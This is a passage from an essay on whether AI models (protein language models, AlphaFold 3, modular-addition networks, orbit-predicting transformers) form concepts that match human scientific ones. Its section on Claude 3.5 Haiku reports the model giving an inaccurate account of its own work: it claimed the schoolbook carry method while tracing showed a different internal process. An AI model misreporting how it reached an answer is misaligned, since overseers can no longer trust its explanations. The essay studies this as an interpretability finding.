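Biologists measure protein structures in the laboratory or predict them with physics-based software, rather than working them out by eye from the sequence, so these models don't outperform people in the way AlphaZero does. But AlphaFold 3 does outperform the software. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) cites a benchmark on fitting small molecules into proteins. When the programs were given the binding site, AlphaFold 3 was right over 93 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for a standard physics-based program.

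Researchers therefore compare a protein model's concepts with scientific concepts instead of the judgment of expert players. Curators have recorded many of these scientific concepts in databases, protein by protein, so they are as convenient for researchers as Stockfish's formulas were in chess. A protein language model never sees the curators' labels during training, so it must have learned any of these concepts from the sequences.

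### Known biology inside a protein language model

Unlike a linear probe, a *sparse autoencoder* can look for concepts that nobody has chosen in advance. Researchers could also look at single neurons, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder instead rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a large learned list:

**x** ≈ **b** + Σ *f*ᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

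Here **x** is the activations for one amino acid, **d**ᵢ is the direction representing feature *i*, *f*ᵢ(**x**) is how strongly that feature is active, and **b** is a constant. Training minimizes the error in reconstructing **x** plus a penalty on feature activity, so most features are zero most of the time.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activations (2, 2) could be two units each of the first and second directions, or two units of the third alone. The autoencoder tends to use the third because that takes less activity. This is how a list can hold many more features than the layer has neurons.

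Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, applied this method to the smallest version of ESM-2, a protein language model from Meta. This version has six layers of 320 neurons, and for each layer they trained a list of 10,240 features on 5 million proteins. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a hand-curated database. The concepts include binding sites, structural patterns and whole functional regions, called domains.

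Scoring a match was harder than it sounds, because the features were often much narrower than the labels. One feature is active on just two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, and such a domain is hundreds of amino acids long. The feature is never wrong, but it covers only 1.1 percent of the labeled amino acids. Simon and Zou therefore used two different units:

- *Precision* is the share of the amino acids activating the feature that carry the label.
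- *Recall* is the share of labeled domains in which the feature is active at least once.

The tyrosine recombinase feature gets a recall of 1 by this definition. The two numbers combine into a single score, F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A feature counted as matching a concept if its F1 was above 0.5 on one set of 25,000 proteins and again on a second set. In the best layers, the results were:

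| | Single neurons | Autoencoder features | Features of a network with shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number per layer | 320 | 10,240 | 10,240 |
| Number matching a concept | 46 | 2,548 | 0 |
| Different concepts matched | 15 | 143 | 0 |

*From conservation scores to language models* (Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues, 2026), a review of tools for interpreting genetic variants, lists the number of matching features as 2,309 instead of 2,548. Its figures for neurons and concepts are the same as Simon and Zou's.

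There were 32 times as many autoencoder features as neurons, which exaggerates the contrast between 2,548 matches and 46. As a share, 25 percent of features matched a known concept, compared with 14 percent of neurons. The rise in the number of concepts matched, from 15 to 143, is more informative. The shuffled network is the most useful comparison because it had just as many features. Hundreds of them matched individual amino acids, which are visible in the input, but none matched binding sites or other biological concepts, so the features that do must come from what ESM-2 learned.

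Even so, 143 is only a third of the 433 concepts. Part of the reason may be that this version of ESM-2 has only 8 million adjustable parameters. According to a later version of *InterPLM*, an ESM-2 with 650 million parameters contains substantially more of the concepts known to biologists.

A feature can also match a label without having the same boundary. A feature that is active somewhere in every labeled domain scores 0.52 even if 65 percent of its activity falls outside those domains. Simon and Zou describe three features that all matched the same label, a tube-shaped structure called a beta barrel in one family of bacterial receptors. The first scored 0.998 and responds almost only to that family. The others scored 0.793 and 0.611 because they respond to beta barrels more generally. All three make sense to a biologist, but only the first has nearly the same boundary as the label.

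Simon and Zou changed some of ESM-2's features to find out whether the model uses them. Collagen, the protein in tendons and skin, has the amino acid glycine at every third position, and three features respond to this pattern. The researchers took a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden amino acid three places later, then increased these features at the glycine only. ESM-2 then gave a higher probability that the hidden amino acid was also glycine. Increasing features that respond to glycine in general had no effect at the hidden position. So the model uses a concept of a repeating pattern, though this is about the simplest pattern they could have tested.

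*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* connects the features to laboratory measurements by counting, for each mutation, the positions at which it switched off a feature for a known concept. The higher this count, the more function the protein had lost in experiments. The features had not been trained on those experiments.

### A genome model and its idea of a virus

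Evo 2 is a DNA counterpart to the protein model ESM-2. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization, trained it on 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). Goodfire, a company that specializes in examining neural networks, trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 26 of the 32-layer version, according to its report *Interpreting Evo 2*. Goodfire found features for the stretches of DNA that code for proteins, for the boundaries between the parts of a gene that cells keep and those they cut out, and for two common shapes in folded proteins, helices and sheets. The features for protein shapes are the most surprising, because Evo 2 works only with DNA letters, and a cell has to translate those letters into a protein before anything can fold.

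In a broader test, *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* compared Evo 2's features with its raw activations on 55 concepts from human genomics. The features were easier to interpret for 42 of the concepts.

One Evo 2 feature looks like a familiar concept but has an unusual boundary. It responds to *prophages*, viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome, and to *spacers*, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store between repeated sequences as a record of past infections. A biologist would also group these together, since both come from viruses. But the feature stayed active when Evo 2's developers scrambled the letters of the spacers. They took this as a sign that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses and hasn't simply memorized viral sequences.

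That is a reasonable reading, but a scrambled spacer doesn't come from a virus, and a biologist who knew about the scrambling would no longer call the sequence viral. The feature seems to respond partly to a place where viral DNA usually sits, regardless of the sequence there.

In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) tested the same feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. It responded cleanly to the prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or responded to something else. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations and about 0.79 for geNomad, a conventional tool.

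Some of the apparent errors may come from mistakes in the reference data. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed 305 regions that had no prophage label but were flagged by at least two genome models. They judged 22 to be likely prophages that the annotators had missed and another 92 to be possible ones. Most of the remaining 191 had only a weak viral signal or were other kinds of mobile DNA, which share many of a prophage's traits. The models' category may be closer to "DNA that moves between genomes" than to "prophage". Biologists have a word for that too, so the category would have a different boundary from "prophage" but wouldn't be a new concept.

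### Features that match nothing known

Swiss-Prot's concepts account for fewer than 20 percent of the features that Simon and Zou found across ESM-2's layers. The remaining features could represent undiscovered biology, or they could have one of several more mundane explanations.

For one thing, the list of known concepts is short. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main database of short functional patterns in the proteins of plants, animals and fungi had only about 350 entries as of 2025, because finding each one takes laborious experiments. A feature can easily match something biologists know well but haven't entered in a database. Other features may be too broad or too narrow to pass the matching rule. Some may be by-products of the autoencoder, which has to fill its list of features. Bulloni and colleagues add that unmatched features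 in genome models may reflect accidents of the training data, such as differences in how often the letters G and C occur.

Simon and Zou used a language model to narrow down these possibilities. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet information on about 40 proteins that activated a feature to different degrees and asked it to describe the feature. Claude then used the description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72.

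The accuracy of a feature's description was barely correlated with how well the feature matched Swiss-Prot (0.11). This suggests that many of the unmatched features can be described in existing terms. One of them responds to the hexapeptide beta helix, a structure biologists have named but Swiss-Prot doesn't label. If a model that learned from human writing can describe a feature, the feature is probably not an alien concept.

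However, Claude also had Swiss-Prot's information about each protein, and it had to predict only the feature's strongest activation anywhere in the protein. A description like "active in sugar-transferring enzymes" could therefore score well without identifying what in those enzymes activates the feature.

Researchers can test a feature without describing it in words by comparing its activity with the protein's folded shape. Simon and Zou found the amino acid at which a feature was most active and measured the feature's activity on others within 6 ångströms in the folded protein (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter). They compared this with the result after randomly shuffling the activity, using up to 100 proteins per feature. Amino acids that are far apart in the chain can end up next to each other when it folds, and ESM-2 wasn't trained on folded structures. A feature that is repeatedly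 active on such neighbors is therefore very unlikely to be noise, though it could still be something biologists already know.

The clearest practical successes have been in finding missing database labels. One feature is active on a single amino acid in a pattern called a Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that activated it strongly had a Nudix label, and another database, InterPro, lists the motif for the remaining protein. Reviewers of *InterPLM* thought an ordinary search for similar sequences would probably have found the same thing. In any case, the feature completed a record but didn't teach biologists a new concept.

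To count as a discovery, a feature that nobody could name would have to lead to a prediction, and an experiment would have to confirm the prediction. The published examples mostly stop at the prediction:

- Simon and Zou used one feature to propose where certain bacterial enzymes hold a sugar compound and a magnesium ion, and wrote that the proposal needed further validation.
- Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, found ESM-2 features that help to predict a protein's properties but have no known function. They treat these as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms.
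- *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* examined nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Its features picked out amino acids already known to help nanobodies withstand heat, along with others that the paper calls "previously uncharacterized candidate stabilizing residues".

The nanobody result may be the easiest to test, because a laboratory could replace the candidate amino acids one by one and measure the temperature at which each altered nanobody unfolds. But a positive result might show only that a familiar kind of stabilization occurs in an unfamiliar place. The CRISPR-like enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September 2026 came from AI agents searching DNA databases, so it isn't an example of an unnamed feature leading to a discovery either.

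### Binding sites that should no longer work

Masters and colleagues built cases in which a chemist knows roughly what should happen and checked whether the models' predictions matched, rather than looking inside a model for human concepts.

A *binding site* is a pocket in a protein that holds a particular smaller molecule. The molecule stays there because its shape fits and because the amino acids around it attract it. ATP, which cells use to carry energy, has a strongly negative end, and positively charged amino acids in the pocket hold on to it. Masters and colleagues started with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, and identified the 11 amino acids whose side chains touch the ATP. They replaced all 11 in three ways:

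1. With glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes nearly everything that attracted the ATP.
2. With phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water, so that the pocket fills up.
3. With whatever differed most from the original in size and polarity. For example, small polar amino acids became large oily ones.

They gave the altered sequences to AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They also ran physics simulations to estimate how much of the time the ATP would stay bound:

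| Binding site | Time bound in simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61% | All put ATP in the site |
| Glycine | 42% | All keep it there in much the same position |
| Phenylalanine | 0% | Two keep it fully inside, and the others move it only partly |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0% | All keep it in the site |

In several of the predictions, atoms of the ATP overlapped with atoms of the protein, which is physically impossible.

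The glycine result is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the ATP keeps some contacts with the protein's backbone and is bound 42 percent of the time in the simulation. A model that leaves it in place therefore isn't clearly wrong. With phenylalanine or dissimilar amino acids, the simulation clearly contradicts that placement.

CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so they might have memorized it. Masters and colleagues therefore repeated the test on another protein, MEK1, with a drug-like molecule that none of the models had trained on. RoseTTAFold All-Atom got the unaltered version wrong. The other three models got it right, and their predictions stayed nearly the same after every alteration.

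They then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes from a standard collection. Among its confident predictions, AlphaFold 3 placed the molecule correctly in 78 percent of the original complexes. After the alterations, the molecule was still in its original position in 42 to 52 percent, depending on the type of alteration. AlphaFold 3 therefore moved the molecule in a substantial minority of the cases it had gotten right, so it responds to the contents of the pocket, but far less than it should. Having more training examples of a protein made no difference to how it responded, which counts against the simplest kind of memorization.

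Changes to the smaller molecule gave more mixed results. Masters and colleagues took glucose in its binding site and blocked its five attachment points one at a time. Chai-1 moved the glucose away after the first change, and Masters and colleagues praise it for responding as expected. But in their own simulation, glucose with one point blocked was still bound 81 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for unaltered glucose. The share fell to 6 percent only after the second change. The three models that barely reacted to the first change were therefore closer to the simulation than Chai-1. As more points were blocked, AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom gradually moved the glucose out, while Boltz-1 still placed it near the site with all five blocked.

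The final test replaced ATP's negative end with positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel. The simulation never had these molecules in the original position. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 shifted the molecule partway out of the pocket once it carried three positive charges, and the other two models hardly changed their predictions.

### Why the models keep the molecule in place

Masters and colleagues think this happens largely because of the models' input. Most of these models search a database for the protein's natural relatives and line up their sequences in an *alignment*. They may also look up known structures of similar proteins. Changing 11 amino acids in a chain of hundreds probably won't change which relatives the search returns, so most of the input still describes a protein with a working binding site.

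On this account, the models find the pocket mainly by recognizing the protein's family, whereas a chemist would work it out from the forces between atoms. The two methods almost always agree on natural proteins, because a protein that lost its whole binding site but kept everything else would rarely survive evolution. The Go programs had a similar problem with circular groups, since ordinary games almost never included positions where a shortcut and the correct rule gave different answers. In both cases, the AI's method differs from the human one, and the resulting concept covers a different set of cases.

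The alignment can't explain every failure of this kind. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports that predicted structures stay the same after mutations that should physically change them. ESMFold works from a single sequence, without an alignment, though its language model may have learned the same information about protein families during training.

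The tests are arguably somewhat unfair to the models. The models always return a complete structure, so they have to place the molecule somewhere even if it doesn't bind, and they trained almost entirely on combinations that do exist. But they could have put the molecule elsewhere on the protein's surface or reported low confidence. Masters and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3's confidence was little help in identifying the cases where it wrongly left the molecule in place.

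Another defense is that the models work well in normal use. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes earlier searches for drug candidates in which AlphaFold 2 structures led to as many candidates as experimental structures did, and equally good ones. That's a strong argument for using the models, but normal use wouldn't reveal whether their concepts have different boundaries from human ones.

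### Whether AlphaFold learned an energy function

Some evidence points the other way. In physics, an *energy function* assigns a number to every possible shape of a protein, and the protein usually settles into a shape with a low number. If AlphaFold had learned something like this, it would share a central concept scientists use to explain folding.

*Protein Language Models and Structure Prediction* (2022) summarizes Roney and Ovchinnikov's 2022 argument that AlphaFold can learn a highly accurate energy function and uses evolutionary information to find a shape with low energy. That information comes from an alignment of related proteins. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often accompanies a compensating mutation in the other, so comparing many relatives reveals which pairs are in contact. This gives AlphaFold a rough shape to start from, and the energy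 function can then refine it. As evidence, Roney and Ovchinnikov showed that AlphaFold could judge the quality of candidate structures very well without an alignment.

In the same year, Outeiral, Nissley and Deane published "Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding". *Match and Correct* (2026), a study of AlphaFold's internal layers, cites both. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Outeiral and colleagues studied the steps by which a chain folds, and a model could have learned which final shape is stable without learning how a protein gets there.

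A learned energy function is also compatible with the failures that Masters and colleagues found. Roney and Ovchinnikov studied AlphaFold 2 and the shapes of proteins on their own, whereas the binding-site tests used later models and added a second molecule. Because the model learns its energy function from real structures, that function could rank plausible shapes of natural proteins accurately and still be badly wrong about a pocket filled with 11 phenylalanines, which resembles nothing in the training data. If the alignment determines where the search starts, an unchanged alignment would also lead the model back to the old pocket, and an unreliable energy function might not move the molecule out.

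AlphaFold would then have a concept of energy that matches a physicist's for natural proteins but fails for artificial ones. A physicist's formula has limits too, but it applies the same forces to every arrangement of atoms, including ones that never evolved. Repeating Roney and Ovchinnikov's test on altered binding sites would show whether the learned energy function fails there or the model uses it too little.

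### Scientific models that agree with one another

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that different models of the same matter will end up with similar concepts. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, tested a similar prediction on 59 models. Some take molecules as strings of letters, some take the positions of atoms in space, some work on proteins, and a few are general language models.

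The researchers gave different models the same molecules or materials and recorded the activations of the last hidden layer. Activations from two models aren't directly comparable, because the models may have different numbers of neurons. So their main measure compares each molecule's neighbors, which are the molecules to which a model gives similar activations. Two models score as more aligned if, for example, both give methanol and ethanol similar activations and put benzene far from both. They count as fully aligned if every molecule has the same neighbors in both models, even if the activations themselves differ.

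Models that read strings and models that use atomic positions were more alike than the best-matched pairs of language and vision models in earlier research. Protein models that read sequences and those that read structures were nearly twice as similar as the best pairs of string and atomic-position models for small molecules. The better a model predicted the energy of materials, the more it resembled the best model.

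One exception to that trend was MACE-OFF, a model that predicted the energies of small molecules very well but represented them differently from the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues suspect that it learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of chemistry, and it does worse than another leading model on a more varied test. Still, its results show that a model can be accurate on a set of molecules without representing them the way other accurate models do.

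Most of the models that use atomic positions had trained on solid materials, and the researchers also tested them on large molecules from a different dataset. On familiar materials, the weak models had each formed a different flawed representation. On the unfamiliar molecules, nearly all models performed poorly, but they became more alike by several overall measures because they had all lost the information that distinguishes one such molecule from another. Their remaining similarities depended mostly on their design, whereas the training data had mattered most on familiar materials.

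So a high similarity score can mean that both models found the right structure or that both missed it. Even on familiar inputs, the materials models agree partly because they learned from energies that people had calculated with the same general method, an approximation to quantum mechanics called density functional theory. Models that imitate the same calculations should become more alike as they improve, even where the calculations differ from nature. Models trained on the same dataset were also more alike than models with the same design and different data.

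None of the comparisons involves a human concept. The scores measure how similarly two models group molecules, not whether a chemist would group them that way or have a name for the groups. The general language models have an indirect link to human concepts because they learned from human text, and their activations resembled those of the chemistry models that read strings. But both kinds of model were reading the same strings, so the resemblance may come from the notation rather than from anything chemists wrote about the molecules. To test whether the models group molecules as chemists do, researchers could ask chemists which molecules are most alike and compare their answers with the molecules each model represents as most similar.

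Similarity scores, like probe scores, would barely reflect a disagreement that appears only in rare cases. When Masters and colleagues filled CDK2's binding site with dissimilar amino acids, all four models put the ATP in the same place, although a chemist looking at the pocket would have seen that it couldn't stay there.

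## Weaker networks that already work differently from people

AlphaZero, KataGo and AlphaFold 3 are unusually good at their tasks, so their differences from people might come from their skill. Networks no better than people at a task can serve as a comparison group. If they also differ from people, divergence doesn't require superhuman skill.

### Addition on a circle

In addition modulo 113, the numbers start again from 0 after 112, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12. A person works out 60 + 70 by getting 130 and subtracting 113, which leaves 17.

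In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 60 comes after 59. At first it memorized the training sums and failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it got nearly all of those right too.

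The researchers then worked out how. The network places each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the *frequency* *k* is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. It stores the cosine and sine of that angle and combines two numbers using

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

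This gives the position of the sum on the circle. A full turn leads back to the same point, so there is no need to subtract 113. The network then gives each possible answer *c* the score

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

With *k* = 14, the number 60 is at 156.1 degrees (cosine −0.914, sine 0.405) and 70 is at 242.1 degrees (cosine −0.468, sine −0.884). The first identity gives 0.428 + 0.358, or about 0.79, and the second gives −0.189 + 0.808, or about 0.62. These are the cosine and sine of 38.2 degrees, the angle for 17.

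However, 25 is only about three degrees away and scores 0.998, so one frequency hardly separates the two. The trained network relied on five frequencies and added up their scores. With equal weights, three of the possible answers to 60 + 70 would score:

| Frequency *k* | 17 (correct) | 18 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 |
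| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | −1.967 | 1.395 |

A weighted sum of these five waves explained 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed all the others instead.

The network clearly uses a different method from people, since nobody could tell from its answers alone that it was rotating points around a circle. But once the researchers found the method, they could describe every step with school trigonometry, whereas nobody has yet described most of the patterns in AlphaZero's later layers.

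### Similar networks, different algorithms

Networks that learn this task don't all use the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a study by Zhong and colleagues, who called the method above the "clock" and found a second one, the "pizza". Which one a network learned depended on its training settings, and some networks contained both.

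The pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between them instead of adding their angles. If *A* and *B* are the two angles, the midpoint is

½(cos *A* + cos *B*, sin *A* + sin *B*) = cos((*A* − *B*)/2) × (cos((*A* + *B*)/2), sin((*A* + *B*)/2))

The last bracket depends only on *A* + *B*, so the line from the center of the circle through the midpoint identifies the sum. The factor in front is close to zero when the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint then lies near the center, and that frequency gives little information about the answer.

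Researchers can also give a plausible but wrong description of a network's method. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended Nanda and colleagues' analysis to other tasks with a similar mathematical structure, such as combining permutations (ways of reordering a list), to test whether networks converge on one algorithm. According to McCracken and colleagues, a later team reverse-engineered networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found that they used a different algorithm from the one the 2023 paper proposed.

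McCracken and colleagues argue that the modular-addition networks do share a more abstract strategy, one that resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem recovers a number from its remainders, each of which narrows down the candidates. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

The frequencies do something similar, though less exactly. In the example above, the three numbers that score highest on frequency 14 are 9, 17 and 25, while the top three on frequency 35 are 17, 59 and 88. Only 17 is in both groups. Two other numbers, 1 and 33, score above 0.9 on both frequencies, but their lower scores on the other three frequencies leave their totals well below that of 17. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks with up to four layers. They also showed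 that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

Whether these networks use the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. An abstract description is enough to explain why the answers are correct. Someone who wanted to edit a network, or predict which sums would be hardest for it, would need to know whether it used the clock or the pizza algorithm. At either level of detail, the method is unlike a person's, which is to add the two numbers and subtract 113, so the networks' similarity to one another doesn't make them more like people.

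### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Unlike the modular-addition network, language models are trained on many explanations of arithmetic, so one might expect them to add the way people do. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59, a sum most adults can do in their heads.

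The researchers built a stand-in for the model from 30 million features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, with only a few active at once. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others. To learn what an addition feature responds to, they recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

Haiku's computation splits into two paths that run at the same time:

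- One path estimates the size of the answer. It combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and arrives at "the sum is near 92".
- The other path fixes the last digit. It combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and arrives at "the sum ends in 5".

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The rough estimate can be off by a few units without changing the answer, and neither path has to carry a 1.

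The researchers then asked Haiku how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But when they traced the answer in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before, so Haiku hadn't switched to the schoolbook method. They say the mismatch arose because Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that nothing forced to match those explanations.

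Haiku's method also differs from the way people add, but less than rotating points around a circle does. Like many people, Haiku has memorized the sums of single digits, and people often estimate the size of an answer too. Researchers could describe the method in two sentences of plain English.

Haiku could presumably have written those two sentences too, since every word in them is ordinary. Its explanation was wrong even though neither Haiku nor people lacked the concepts for a correct one. That matters for the plan to have AI assistants translate the concepts of more advanced systems, because an assistant may give a fluent, humanlike account of a computation without having any access to it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) notes that the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers", and in this example asking the model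 did not reveal the strategy it had used.

The last-digit feature is also active in text that isn't written as a sum. One example is a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and should last about 39 minutes will end at minute 45. Another is academic citations. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995, and the model can get the last digit of that year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A person would probably never think of a citation as an addition problem, but the underlying idea is familiar.

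The method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. The stand-in model also reproduces Haiku imperfectly, so the researchers checked their findings by changing features in Haiku itself. Newer models may do addition differently.

### Predicting planets without Newton's law

In both addition examples, researchers could say exactly what the network computes. They have had less success with a network that predicts the motion of planets. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses in the early 1600s, which was enough to predict them. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also applies to falling objects and tides:

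*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the laws behind them, as physics did in moving from Kepler to Newton. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an r² above 0.9999. Its average squared error when forecasting 100 steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

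The researchers used an *inductive-bias probe* to find out what the transformer had learned. Unlike a linear probe, it doesn't use activations. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalize in one way rather than another when a few examples fit several possible rules.

The idea is easiest to see in the board game Othello, where different orders of moves can lead to the same board. Suppose a network learns from a few examples to label games 0 or 1, and the labels depend only on the current board. Many rules could fit the examples, so a new game has no single right label. But if the network represents each game by its current board, it should give the same label to any two games that have reached the same board.

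For orbits, the test works as follows:

1. Choose the description to test. In Newton's, the *state* of a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies, and it determines everything that happens next.
2. Create 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, a different simple rule turns the state into a number.
3. Train a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset for a short time, so that it learns to predict that number from the sequence of positions.
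4. Give all 100 copies the same new orbits and record their predictions.
5. Measure how closely the predictions for any two orbits match, and compare this with an *oracle*, a simple model that learns from the same datasets but receives the true state.

For two inputs *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ, the measure in the last step is

similarity = −average over *D* of (*m*_D(*x*ᵢ) − *m*_D(*x*ⱼ))²

where *m*_D is the copy trained on dataset *D*. If the transformer represents the Newtonian state, two inputs that the oracle treats as similar should also be similar for the transformer. They often weren't. It made different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state and similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

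### Five force laws from one network

Vafa and colleagues also trained the transformer to predict the strength of the gravitational force and looked for a formula that matched its predictions. They used symbolic regression, which searches through combinations of simple operations for one that fits the data. On five random samples of solar systems, it returned five different formulas, including

- *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁))
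- *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁)

The same procedure returned Newton's law all five times when applied to an oracle. It again returned a wrong formula, *F* ∝ *m*₁/e^*r*, for a transformer trained only on pairs of bodies with similar masses.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the five formulas came from five samples of a single trained network's predictions. Symbolic regression returns a formula even when no simple one fits well, and in that case the formula can easily change from one sample to the next. The first formula above can only vary between 0.54 and 1, while the planets' masses alone differ by a factor of up to 10,000, so it can hardly be a law the network is using. The results show that the network's force predictions follow neither Newton's law nor, apparently, any other compact rule.

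The Othello results give a better idea of what a network might learn instead. Networks trained on game records chose legal moves about 99 percent of the time or more, but did poorly on the inductive-bias probe. They were more likely to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. When one network had to reconstruct the board, it often got some of the pieces wrong and still had the right set of legal moves. It had learned as much about the board as its training task required. Its concept of "the same position" seems to have a different boundary from a player's, because it groups together boards that a player would keep apart.

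A network can score poorly on this probe and still have learned something about the board. On the new task of judging which color had more pieces, the trained transformer was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for one that started from scratch.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions from an orbit and the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions for the other positions were poor. These models were trained on a great deal of physics, so their difficulty was probably in recognizing when to apply Newton's law. The result is weak evidence about current models, which are far stronger.

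### Training choices that bring out Newton's description

In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa describes the study as a test of whether AI has so far moved from predictions to world models, not whether it can. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed that a transformer's training can make a large difference.

They first blame the way the original transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn from examples which bins were neighbors, and it learned this only partly. A linear probe recovered the true coordinates from the network's representations of the bins with an r² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Because the network couldn't measure distances accurately, it had little chance of finding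 a law that depends on distance.

Liu and colleagues made three changes:

- They gave the transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers.
- They added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught it to recover from its own small errors instead of letting them build up.
- They limited how many past positions it could see.

The third change decided which description it learned. In Newton's physics, two recent positions are enough to predict the next one if the time step is short. They give the planet's location and approximate velocity, and the force at that location gives the change in velocity. With a hundred positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it. Linear probes for the two descriptions gave these r² scores:

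| Past positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The transformer with the longer context therefore represents orbits in Kepler's terms rather than Newton's. It also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise, so training for accuracy alone would favor it on this task.

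Liu and colleagues made the problem easier by using data in which every planet orbits the same fixed sun, so the force depends only on the planet's position. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the stars had different masses, so a network would have had to work out each star's mass from the motion around it.

The evidence also comes from linear probes, and high scores can be misleading. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) found that some function of the activations correlated with a pendulum's energy at up to 0.908 in untrained networks. Bao used more flexible functions than a linear probe, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the scores of about 0.9 in the table may not mean much. Liu and colleagues' case depends mainly on the rise to nearly 1.

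Bao's trained networks provide some evidence of convergence. Three networks that learned only from pendulum videos each developed a quantity that stayed nearly constant as the pendulum swung and correlated with its energy at about 0.97. Bao found these quantities with a search that used no definition of energy. The search found nothing comparable in networks trained on a pendulum that loses energy to friction.

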